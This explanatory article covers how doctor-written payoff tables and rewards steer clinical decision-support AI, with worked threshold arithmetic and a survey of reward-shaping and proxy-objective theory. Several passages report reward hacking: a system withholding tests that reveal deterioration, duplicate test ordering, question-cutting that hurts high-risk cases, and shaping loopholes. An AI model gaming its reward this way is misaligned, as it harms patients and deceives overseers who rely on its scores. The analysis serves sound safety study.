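# Hand-written payoff tables in clinical decision-support AI: how doctors' numbers shape what the system optimises

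## What a payoff table is and how a diagnostic tool uses it

Clinical decision-support software takes information about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory results and images, and gives a doctor a list of likely diagnoses, a warning, or a suggested test or treatment. In the United States, Congress excluded some of these functions from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which ones.

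Some diagnostic tools choose their advice by maximising a score. In some of these, the score comes from a payoff table, which is a list of values that people have assigned to outcomes, diagnoses or patient states. For example, a table might subtract 50 points for a missed cancer. Doctors often supply these numbers from their own judgement. Changing one number can reverse the advice a patient gets, even when the medical facts stay the same.

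### An estimate and a set of values

A tool of this kind has two parts. One estimates the probability of each possible diagnosis, say 10% for a cancer and 90% for something harmless. The other stores the values and uses them to turn the probabilities into advice. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* makes the same distinction between predictive modelling, which aims to match a physician's judgement about the patient, and decision-making, which aims to find the action that scores highest under a chosen measure.

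Patient records can show that a probability estimate is wrong. If 30 out of 100 patients with a 10% estimate turn out to have the disease, the estimate was too low. Counting patients can't show in the same way that a missed cancer should score −50 rather than −20, because that payoff depends on what somebody cares about and how much.

Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, is an early and very clear example of the separation. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes it in detail. The program covered more than 60 diseases and revised the probability of each one as a pathologist entered what was visible under the microscope. Separately, it stored a utility for every combination of true disease and stated diagnosis. A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the person whose preferences count.

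Heckerman's example shows why every combination needs a number. Hodgkin's disease is a cancer, and mononucleosis is a benign illness that can resemble it. A pathologist who mistakes Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis leaves a cancer untreated. The opposite mistake puts a patient through painful and debilitating treatment for a cancer they don't have. An accuracy score counts each mistake as one error, whereas a table of utilities can score one as far worse than the other.

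For each option, the tool multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Decision theorists call this total the option's expected utility. The tool then selects the option with the highest expected utility.

### A table with four cells

Suppose a tool has to choose between working up a patient's suspected disease, by ordering scans or biopsies to confirm it or rule it out, and dismissing the suspicion. The payoffs below are invented.

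| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Work up | +10 | −5 |
| Dismiss | −50 | 0 |

The estimating part puts the chance of disease at 10%. The two options then score:

- Work up: 0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × (−5) = 1 − 4.5 = −3.5
- Dismiss: 0.10 × (−50) + 0.90 × 0 = −5

Both totals are negative, and the tool advises a work-up because that total is less negative. Among 100 such patients, ten of whom have the disease, working up everyone gains 100 points for the ten true cases and loses 450 on the other ninety, for a total of −350. Dismissing everyone loses 500.

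Suppose somebody on the development team decides that −50 is excessive and changes it to −20. Work-up still scores −3.5, but dismissal now scores 0.10 × (−20) = −2, so the advice changes from work-up to dismissal. The patient, the scan and the 10% probability of disease are the same. The decision threshold is the probability of disease above which acting is worth more than not acting. The new number raises it from about 8% to about 14%, and this patient's 10% lies between the two.

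Lowering the estimated chance of disease can also reverse the advice. With the payoff for a missed case restored to −50 and the chance of disease at 5%, work-up scores −4.25 and dismissal −2.5, so the tool again advises dismissal. A doctor who sees only the word "dismiss" therefore cannot tell whether the estimated chance of disease was low or the table set a small penalty for missing it. The doctor could check the probability against the patient's chart, but the penalty is a value judgement that the doctor and the patient may not share.

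### Grids, states and steps

Real payoff tables take three forms, and some tools combine them.

In a diagnostic payoff table, each row is a disease the patient may actually have and each column is a diagnosis the tool may give, so 60 diseases make 3,600 cells. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) describes filling each cell by asking a decision-maker how undesirable it would be to have one disease and be diagnosed with another. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023), Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues used a table that dermatologists wrote for seven kinds of skin lesion.

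Another form of payoff table assigns a value to the patient's condition, regardless of the stated diagnosis. Each possible state, such as "sepsis" or "no infection found", has a number. *From Data to Optimal Decision Making* (Tsoukalas, Albertson and Tagkopoulos, 2015) describes a tool for recommending antibiotics that uses values from physicians, ranging from 100,000 for a healthy patient to −100,000 for death. The tool cannot observe the patient's state directly, so it estimates the probability of each state and updates these estimates as new measurements arrive. It favours the drugs that, in past records, tended to precede a move to a better state. Nobody assigned a value to any drug, so the recommendations depend entirely on the values of the states and the patterns in the records.

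The remaining form gives points for each step, which suits tools that gather information before reaching a conclusion. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records*, Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2024) trained systems on synthetic patient records to diagnose anaemia and lupus. A correct diagnosis earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. In the lupus version, each test also carried a penalty.

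*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) combines a payoff table with a penalty of 0.03 per question. The system questions a simulated patient and then chooses a final action, whose payoff depends on how ill the patient really is. An action worth 0.90, chosen after three questions, scores 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. A fourth question is worth asking only if its answer is expected to improve the payoff of the final decision by more than 0.03, so the size of the penalty controls how thorough the system is.

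Some payoff tables in the medical literature don't come from doctors. Murphy and Saenz describe their numbers as experimental assumptions that no clinical expert has validated. For a medical experiment in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), the researchers had ChatGPT produce both the table and a clinical justification for it. They intended the experiment only as a proof of concept and said that any other reasonable table would give the same findings. Still, readers can't tell from a table alone whether its numbers came from a chatbot or a panel of specialists.

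### Tools that learn from rewards

The four-cell example is simple enough to work out on paper, but treating a sepsis patient over several days involves too many possible sequences of treatments to calculate by hand, because each treatment changes which ones make sense next. For problems like this, developers often use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and feedback. The feedback is a number called the reward, which the system receives after a step or at the end of a case, and training aims for the highest total.

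Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, explain the terms of reinforcement learning in a clinical setting. The system takes the clinician's role. The state is the patient's condition, and an action is a treatment. The reward is positive if the patient improves and negative if the patient gets worse or stays the same. Training produces a policy, the rule that determines which action the system recommends in each state.

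During training, the system repeatedly tries sequences of actions under its current policy, adds up the rewards each sequence earned, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring sequences more common. Where doctors have written a payoff table, it supplies the rewards. Nothing else in training marks one result as better than another. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* notes that changing the reward can fundamentally change the resulting policy for this reason. Developers use simulated patients or the records of past ones, because it would be unethical to let a half-trained system experiment on sick people.

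A reward also has to be something a computer can obtain, such as a blood test result or survival to a given day, rather than health itself. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the goal people care about. Even the four-cell table would become a proxy objective if a hospital trained a tool on its own records. The hospital learns of a missed case only when the patient comes back, so the −50 would apply only to those cases. A patient who went elsewhere or died at home could be recorded as a correct dismissal worth 0.

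A proxy tends to track its goal until a system optimises for it, and then the two can diverge. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies it to systems trained on imperfect rewards. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give a hypothetical medical example in which a system decides which tests to order and loses points whenever the results show that a patient is deteriorating. The system could protect its score by no longer suggesting the blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection.

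### Three ways a table can fail

A payoff table can contain the wrong values, an optimiser can exploit a gap in it, or people can misread its numbers. It helps to distinguish these problems because they need different fixes.

The most obvious problem with a payoff table is a wrong value. If patients would put a missed case at −50 and the table has −20, the tool can give poor advice even when its arithmetic is correct. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that divides mistaken rewards into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. The −20 would be a misweighting error. Using a laboratory score as a stand-in for health would be an ontological error, and leaving out what happens after the patient leaves the ward would be a scope error.

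A table can also suit one patient but not another, because preferences vary. Heckerman had noticed that the utilities hardly affected Pathfinder's suggestions about what to look for next, but somewhat affected its choice of diagnosis. He therefore had the program show the probabilities and let people choose the diagnosis when several diseases remained possible. This was one developer's observation about one program, but the caution seems sound wherever a single table has to serve everyone.

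Researchers call exploiting a gap reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal it was meant to represent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy maximises the reward the programmers implemented, regardless of what they intended. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), drawing on earlier formal work, distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary misspecification. In practice, a doctor can find a wrong value by reading the table, whereas a gap may show only in the behaviour of a trained system.

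*MedAction* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that orders tests. During training, the system sometimes repeated a test by ordering an equivalent one under another name. Its developers added a repetition penalty based on the meaning of the tests. Comparing only test names would have missed these repeats.

The experiment by Murphy and Saenz is more worrying and harder to classify. In their diagnostic task, training on the final score raised the average from 0.251 to 0.285, but the score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The system had learned to ask 1.8 questions per case instead of 2.5. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the drop illustrates a danger but can't show how large it is. The payoffs did not favour haste, since the best possible policy under the same table asks about 3.9 questions. The system cut questions because that was an easy way to gain points on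 common cases, and rare emergencies have little effect on an average.

People can easily misread payoff tables, especially when the penalties are large. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) give a driving example with 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, which beats staying parked, even though most people would take the −50 for a strong deterrent. Specialists struggle with this too. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a simple simulated task. Their success rate was 41% higher when they had a measure of how well each function agreed with a person's own rankings than when they had the reward functions alone. The study is small, but its participants work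 with rewards professionally, and most doctors do not.

The person who writes the table can also misjudge it. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) count a reward as misspecified when the resulting policy fails the expectations of the person who wrote the reward, and they trace some failures to that person's mistaken beliefs about the system. In their example, a supervisor wants a machine to reach a safe state but confuses the switch that leads there with one that leads to an unsafe state. The supervisor rewards the wrong switch, and the machine ends up in the unsafe state. Asking the supervisor to reconsider the numbers would not help, because they are correct given what the supervisor believes about the switches.

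## What the numbers decide: thresholds, scale and repeated payoffs

### From four payoffs to one threshold

In the four-cell example, changing the payoff for a missed case from −50 to −20 moved the decision threshold from about 8% to about 14%. Both figures come from a short formula. Call the chance of disease p. Work-up scores p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−5), and dismissal scores p × (−50) + (1 − p) × 0. The threshold is the value of p at which the two scores are equal. Collecting the terms for sick patients on one side and the terms for healthy patients on the other gives:

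p × (10 + 50) = (1 − p) × (0 + 5)

The 60 on the left is the gain from catching a true case, which is the distance between +10 and −50. The 5 on the right is the loss from a needless work-up. Solving for p gives the general rule:

threshold = loss from a needless work-up ÷ (that loss + gain from catching a true case)

The threshold for the original table is 5/65, or 7.7%. Changing −50 to −20 reduces the gain to 30 and raises the threshold to 5/35, or 14.3%.

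The same numbers also set how many needless work-ups are acceptable for each cancer found. With a gain of 60 for finding a cancer and a loss of 5 for each needless work-up, the limit is 12. The −20 table halves that to six. Doctors on a committee would probably find it easier to argue about 12 or six work-ups than about −50 or −20.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in the 1970s, for the choice between treating a patient and withholding treatment. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. Between the two, the test is worth its risks.

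Suppose the four-cell example also includes a blood test that detects 90% of true cases, wrongly flags 10% of healthy people and carries a half-point penalty. Only patients who test positive go on to a work-up. With −50 for a missed case, testing is the best choice for anyone whose chance of disease is between about 1.8% and 38%. With −20, the range is about 3.6% to 53%. The patient with a 10% chance of disease should therefore have the blood test under either table, although the recommendation for this patient depended on the disputed number when the tool had only two options.

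Computer scientists use the same formula for software that sorts cases into classes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) pointed out that a standard classifier, trained to be right as often as possible, in effect uses a threshold of 50%. A diagnostic tool that names the more likely condition therefore also has a payoff table, in which a missed cancer and a needless work-up are equally bad. Elkan recommended training the classifier on the data as they come, then applying the payoffs to the probabilities it produces. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and some common methods give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 7.7% will not reflect the payoffs if 20% of the patients given that probability have the disease.

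### Changes that leave the advice alone

Because the threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, tables that look very different can give identical advice. Elkan notes that multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves the advice unchanged, since it only changes the unit. A table that scores a missed cancer at −50 gives the same advice as one that scores it at −5,000 if every other entry is also multiplied by 100.

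Adding a constant to every entry for one true disease also changes nothing. Whatever the tool advises, a patient with the disease brings in the same extra points, so the comparison between the options stays as it was. Adding 50 to the "disease present" column of the original table gives this one:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Work up | +60 | −5 |
| Dismiss | 0 | 0 |

A missed cancer now scores 0, the same as correctly reassuring a healthy person, but the threshold is still 5/65 and every patient gets the same advice as before. A reader who looked only at that score could easily conclude that whoever wrote the table did not care about missed cancers.

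Elkan describes a two-by-two table as having only one degree of freedom for decisions, because a single ratio calculated from its four numbers determines the advice. Larger tables have more. In a table for 60 diseases, one constant per disease and the unit of measurement can be chosen freely without changing the advice. These choices account for 61 of the 3,600 numbers, which leaves 3,539 that can each make a difference.

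Adding a constant to an *option*, however, can change which option the tool recommends. Adding five points to every work-up, perhaps to encourage caution, would change the work-up row of the original table to +15 and 0. Work-up would then never score worse than dismissal, even for a healthy patient, so the tool would never need to dismiss anyone. Elkan calls this dominance. Anyone can check for it by comparing the rows, without patient data.

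Another mistake is to measure different cells from different baselines. Elkan found this mistake in a well-known dataset on bank loans. Its table gave a cost of 0 for refusing a customer who would have defaulted and 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. The 1 was the profit the bank missed by not making the loan, while the other entries were measured from the bank's position before the decision.

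The medical equivalent is to count a benefit twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. Suppose finding a certain cancer early is worth 50 points to the patient. A doctor might write +50 for catching it and −50 for missing it, which makes the gap between the cells 100 instead of 50. If a needless work-up loses 5 points, the threshold is then 5/105, or 4.8%, when it should be 5/55, or 9.1%.

Rescaling is harmless only if it covers every number the system receives, including those outside the table. Murphy and Saenz penalised their system 0.03 per question, and multiplying only the final payoffs by ten would have made that penalty a tenth as large relative to those payoffs.

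The other condition is that the tool cannot affect which disease or state the patient is in. The original four-cell table gives +10 for a caught cancer and 0 for a healthy person sent home, so it ranks having a treatable cancer above good health. No patient would agree with that ranking, but it never affects the advice of a tool that only gives diagnoses, because the tool can't change whether a patient has cancer. A treatment tool does influence the patient's next state. If somebody added 1,000 points to "sepsis" in a table of patient states, training on that table would reward a system for steering patients towards sepsis or keeping them there.

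### Why a ranking is not enough

A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine the system's advice, although it would be much easier to ask doctors for one than for numbers. In the four-cell example, the order from best to worst is a caught case, a correct dismissal, a needless work-up and a missed case, whether a missed case scores −50 or −20. But the two tables lead to opposite advice for the patient with a 10% chance of disease, because they differ in how much worse a missed case is than a needless work-up.

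The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what such gaps mean in the 1940s. They imagined a person choosing between lotteries, each with known probabilities of various outcomes. If the person's choices follow a few rules of consistency, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. One rule is that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when both come with the same chance of some third outcome. People break this rule in some experiments, so the theory describes consistent choice better than it describes actual patients. For anyone who follows the rules, the numbers are fixed apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

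A number in the middle of a utility scale equates a patient's state with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The antibiotic tool of Tsoukalas and colleagues uses a scale from 100,000 for a healthy patient to −100,000 for death. If these are utilities, a state worth 0 is as good as a coin toss between full health and death, and a state worth 50,000 is as good as a 75% chance of health and a 25% chance of death. A physician who writes 0 to mean "neither good nor bad" may not intend that comparison, but the tool will still use the number that way because it multiplies values by probabilities.

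### Payoffs that repeat

A treatment tool may receive a payoff at every step of a case, rather than just once as with a diagnosis, so its total payoff can depend on how long the case lasts.

Suppose a table gives 10 points when a patient goes home and 1 point for each day a patient is stable on the ward. A doctor could write those numbers to express that going home is ten times as good as being stable. But 11 stable days earn more than an immediate discharge, so the system's best policy under this table may be to keep patients in hospital.

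Repeated penalties also add up. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis system whose reward was 15 points for survival and −15 for death at the end of the case. If its developers had also subtracted 2 points for every day in intensive care to discourage long stays, a patient who recovered after 20 days would score 15 − 40 = −25, while a patient who died on the second day would score −15 − 4 = −19. Adding the same constant to every payoff is harmless in a one-off decision, but when payoffs repeat, it can make an early death score higher than a slow recovery. It is harmless with repeated payoffs only if every case has the same number of steps, because then every policy's total changes by the same amount.

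Developers usually also shrink later payoffs by multiplying each one by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step before it arrives. A payoff 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value with a factor of 0.99, but 12% with a factor of 0.9. Another sepsis system that Riachi and colleagues discuss used a factor of 0.99, and it gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. They note that this penalises late deaths almost as much as early ones.

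With a lower discount factor, the same table would have given far less weight to later outcomes. Suppose a treatment brings an immediate 30 points, say by improving a laboratory value, but turns survival into death 20 steps later. The difference between survival and death is 200 points. At a discount factor of 0.99, that difference is still worth 164 points at the moment of decision, so the system should refuse the treatment. At 0.9 it is worth only 24, so the system should accept. The discount factor is usually set in the training code, so doctors who review only the payoff table would miss a number that can matter more than any of theirs.

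Repetition also creates a problem when people judge a state partly by what it leads to. When a doctor says that "responding to antibiotics" is a good state, much of its value lies in the recovery that may follow. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied rewards that confuse this kind of value with the value a state has in itself. Their example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 point, and a goal worth many points. The system can reach the goal only through the intermediate state. After the goal it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually waits a long time for the next opportunity.

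Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is one in a hundred per step. The best policy heads for the goal whenever it can and averages about 0.19 points per step. Now suppose the person writing the reward gives the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. The system then stays in the intermediate state, because staying earns 1 point per step and heading for the goal averages only about 0.21. Under the true reward, it scores −1 per step, the worst possible average.

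Marklund and colleagues proved that in this example even a slight confusion of means and ends produces the worst outcome, provided the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They have not proved this for more complex settings, but they name two warning signs: the best states cannot be visited often, and some promising but unrewarding state can be visited repeatedly. Hospital care has both, because a cured patient goes home and brings the system no further reward, while a patient can be "improving" for weeks. Their medical example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment asks patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute at first, then for longer. A system rewarded for each short success could keep asking for short ones and never cure the patient.

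### Extra points that do no harm

Developers have a good reason to reward progress during treatment. If the only reward comes when a patient survives or dies, the system gets one number for a long series of treatments and has trouble learning which ones helped. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

Repeated payoffs can go badly wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To help it learn, the developer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back gains a point each time, and the best plan is to keep doing it forever. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving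 towards a goal without penalising it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A sepsis tool that earned points whenever a patient improved, and lost none when the patient got worse, would have the same flaw, because a patient who relapsed and recovered three times would earn it more points than one who recovered once.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which extra points are safe. The developer gives each state a number, called its potential. Each time the system moves from one state to another, it receives:

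extra points = discount factor × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

However the developer chooses the potentials, a policy that was best without the extra points is still best with them, and the reverse.

Suppose, for example, that there is no discounting and that sepsis has a potential of 2, "improving" a potential of 6 and the end of the case a potential of 0. A patient who goes from sepsis to improving to discharge adds 4 extra points and then loses 6, for a total of −2. If the patient relapses once before discharge, the extra points are 4, −4, 4 and −6, which also total −2. If the patient dies straight from sepsis, the total is again −2. Any points gained by entering a state are lost on leaving it, so the total depends only on the state in which the case started, whatever treatment is given.

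The potentials of outcomes that end a case need to be set carefully. In this example, death and discharge both have a potential of 0. If a developer gave discharge a potential of 10 because it is obviously the better outcome, the system would earn 10 more points for every survivor. That may be a good idea, but it changes the system's values, so it belongs in the payoff table, where doctors can see it.

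Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of extra points can make the system prefer a worse policy, unless the developer knows more about how states follow one another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended this work by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies. Klassen adds that potential-based points also preserve nearly optimal policies, which matters because real training seldom finds the best one.

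Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these points has the same effect on learning as changing the system's initial estimates of how good each action is. This suggests that potentials are a sensible place for a doctor's knowledge of prognosis. A prediction such as "patients in this state usually recover", entered as a potential, can speed up learning without changing the system's final goal.

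Riachi and colleagues point to two published sepsis projects whose intermediate rewards do not follow the formula. One combined changes in an organ-failure score with changes in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. It passed each lactate change through a function that flattens large values, so a change of 1 unit counts as 0.76 and a change of 4 units as just under 1.

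Suppose the reward penalises rises in lactate and rewards falls. If a patient's lactate jumps by 4 units in one step and then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four, it ends where it began. Before weighting, the system loses about 1 for the jump and gains about 3.05 for the falls, so its net gain is roughly twice lactate's weight in the reward. A real patient's lactate would be hard to control this way, but simple arithmetic is enough to find the loophole. The doctors who chose lactate on good clinical grounds had no reason to look for it.

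### What theorists have proved about proxies

The shaping theorem assumes that the original reward was correct. A clinical table is more often a proxy objective that leaves things out, and several groups have studied when optimising such a proxy necessarily leads to bad outcomes.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. In a hospital, the objective might cover survival and days in intensive care but leave out pain, confusion and later disability.

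They proved that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum, because moving resources from an unmentioned attribute to a mentioned one could raise the score. They also found that continued optimisation can make the person worse off without limit when two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources, than the one before. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

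The most extreme conclusion does not apply to a tool that picks one diagnosis from a list, because such a tool cannot optimise without limit. The reasoning about resources still applies, at least to treatment tools. If the table omits pain and relieving it lowers the score at all, for example because sedation lengthens the stay, the highest-scoring policy gives no weight to relieving pain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest preventing the system from changing anything its objective does not mention, and regularly revising the objective so that it always covers whatever matters most at that point. With both remedies, their model reaches the best possible outcome. In a clinic, this might mean holding pain relief at its usual level whatever the tool recommends, and updating the payoff table after the tool is in use.

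*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is completely safe, because improving the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only two of the rooms is safe. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner would rather have the two rooms. Roughly, leaving things out is safe as long as all the omitted items together matter less than any single included item. Few payoff tables in medicine could pass that test, since the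 omitted items often include pain and the patient's life after discharge.

The general results depend on which policies the system can choose from. If it can adjust the probability of each action freely, as most trained systems can, Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The reason is close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A system that can mix its actions in any proportion is choosing among lotteries, so the gaps between the numbers have to be right as well as their order. If the system can only choose from a finite list, such as five fixed treatment protocols, they found that there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward but does not treat them all as equal. This proxy need not be a simpler version of the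 true reward, and a developer can know that it exists without knowing what it is.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the result on finite lists, which holds only if the policies differ in more than one respect. (The counts of how often each policy takes each action in each state must not all lie on a single line.) It also extends the theory to systems whose reward is right but whose model of the world is wrong. Such a system can rank the worse of two policies higher because it mispredicts their outcomes. This is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and restricting the system to a finite list no longer guarantees a safe alternative. Many clinical tools learn from a model of how patients respond, built from old records, so they would be open to this error even if every number in the payoff table were right.

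These theorems are easy to overstate. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising a deliberately flawed proxy caused hacking in five of nine settings. Almost every payoff table is hackable in their sense, so a hospital learns very little from being told that its table is.

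*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition of hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as the way people already do the job, and requires the proxy to track the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves a guarantee against hacking in this weaker sense. For a hospital, the obvious base policy is current care, so the test is whether patients do worse with the tool than without it. A comparison of averages can still hide harm to a small group, as the drop for high-risk cases in Murphy and Saenz's experiment suggests.

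*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which examines how much the strength of optimisation matters, proves that for any margin of error, however small, some proxy within that margin leads to catastrophe. But the catastrophic proxy in the proof is artificial, and the paper predicts that natural proxies will do well if they meet a strong accuracy condition.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score outcomes, as payoff tables generally do. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing such an objective ends in catastrophe if the system is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Preventing this through the objective alone would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, far more than a page of numbers can hold. Limiting the system's capabilities by the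 right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. Clinical tools are usually limited already. The sepsis systems that Riachi and colleagues review choose among 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drug doses, which leaves little scope for the extreme strategies these proofs rely on. The risk would grow if a hospital gave a more capable system the same table and let it also order tests, schedule staff and write to patients.

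A theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) covers methods that push a language model's answers towards a higher proxy score by an adjustable amount. Under fairly general conditions, as the push gets stronger, the real quality of the answers either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once. If quality rises and then falls, a developer could in principle stop at the peak, but finding it requires a separate measure of how patients fare, because the proxy score keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall.

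## How doctors' numbers are obtained and whose values they record

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) gives an unusually detailed, step-by-step account of how Pathfinder's developers turned the values of one doctor, Bharat Nathwani, into a payoff table. Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California, also supplied the program's medical knowledge.

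### Filling 3,600 cells

Nathwani first grouped the diseases that had the same treatment and outlook, to avoid judging all 3,600 pairs of true disease and stated diagnosis. All nine types of Hodgkin's disease went into one group, for example, because doctors treated them alike and a patient's outlook depended on the stage of the disease rather than its type. The 36 resulting groups left 1,296 pairs to judge.

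Heckerman and Nathwani then split many of the remaining utilities into parts: how bad a disease is with the right treatment, how much harm a delay does, and how bad the treatment is for someone who doesn't have the disease. Nathwani could then value a needless course of antibiotics once and reuse that value wherever a wrong diagnosis led to one. Splitting the utilities cut the direct judgements he had to make by more than 80%, to fewer than 260. The utility model still took about 60 hours to build, whereas Nathwani supplied 13,736 probabilities for the same program in 39 hours, so each value took him far longer than each probability.

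These shortcuts hold only while medicine stays the same. If researchers found a better treatment for one type of Hodgkin's disease, the developers would have to split the group and assign values to the new pairs.

*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, which Heckerman first presented in 1988, covers an earlier version with 51 diseases, 26 groups and 676 pairs. It reports that Nathwani began by ranking the diseases according to how bad it would be to have each one and be correctly diagnosed. He then put numbers on them, and about halfway through he exclaimed, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" He changed the ranking considerably as he went, so even the ranking was unreliable until he had to quantify it.

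For each wrong diagnosis, Nathwani looked for the most similar pair of disease and diagnosis he had already valued and adjusted for the difference. A patient with sinus hyperplasia, a benign condition of the lymph nodes, who is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease will take several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. Nathwani said he would pay $100 to avoid that, so this pair scored $100 worse than the correct diagnosis. The method is quick, but a mistake in one judgement affects every later judgement based on it.

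### Micromorts and the magic pill

A payoff table has to put a needless course of antibiotics and a missed cancer on the same scale. According to Heckerman, prompt treatment of Hodgkin's disease gave a 90% chance of a cure, but if a pathologist mistook the disease for a viral infection, the chance fell below 20% by the time the patient came back with major symptoms.

Using money as the common unit can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a person would want $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Multiplying both by 10,000 implies that the same person would agree to be killed for $10 million. The decision analyst Ronald Howard avoided this with a model in which the price of a risk is proportional to its size only up to about 1 in 1,000, and above some higher risk the person would refuse any sum.

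In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (1989), Howard called a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort. He put the risk from motor vehicles at about 270 micromorts per person per year.

To find Nathwani's own rate, Heckerman asked him how much he would pay to avoid various chances of death, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. His answers were proportional to the risk to within a factor of two, and their median was $20 per micromort. At that rate, the $100 for avoiding antibiotics became 5 micromorts.

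For serious outcomes, Heckerman asked about the risk of death instead of money. Nathwani imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease, that a pathologist had misdiagnosed it as mononucleosis, and that a magic pill would either cure him or kill him immediately and painlessly. He then gave the risk of death at which taking the pill and refusing it would be equally good to him. If he had said 30% (an invented figure), the misdiagnosis would have counted as 300,000 micromorts, or 60,000 courses of antibiotics.

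The $20 rate looks less reliable than the other numbers. The 1988 paper reports $10 per micromort for the Pathfinder expert, after the same kind of questioning. Every risk in those questions was also at or above the 1 in 1,000 limit, although the rate was meant for risks below it. Halving the rate doubles the weight of each minor harm, because $100 then equals 10 micromorts instead of 5, while the answers about the pill stay the same. For a patient with a 1 in 1,000 chance of syphilis, antibiotics are worth taking at $20 per micromort if untreated syphilis is worse than 5,000 micromorts, but at $10 only if it is worse than 10,000.

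### Putting a price on a better program

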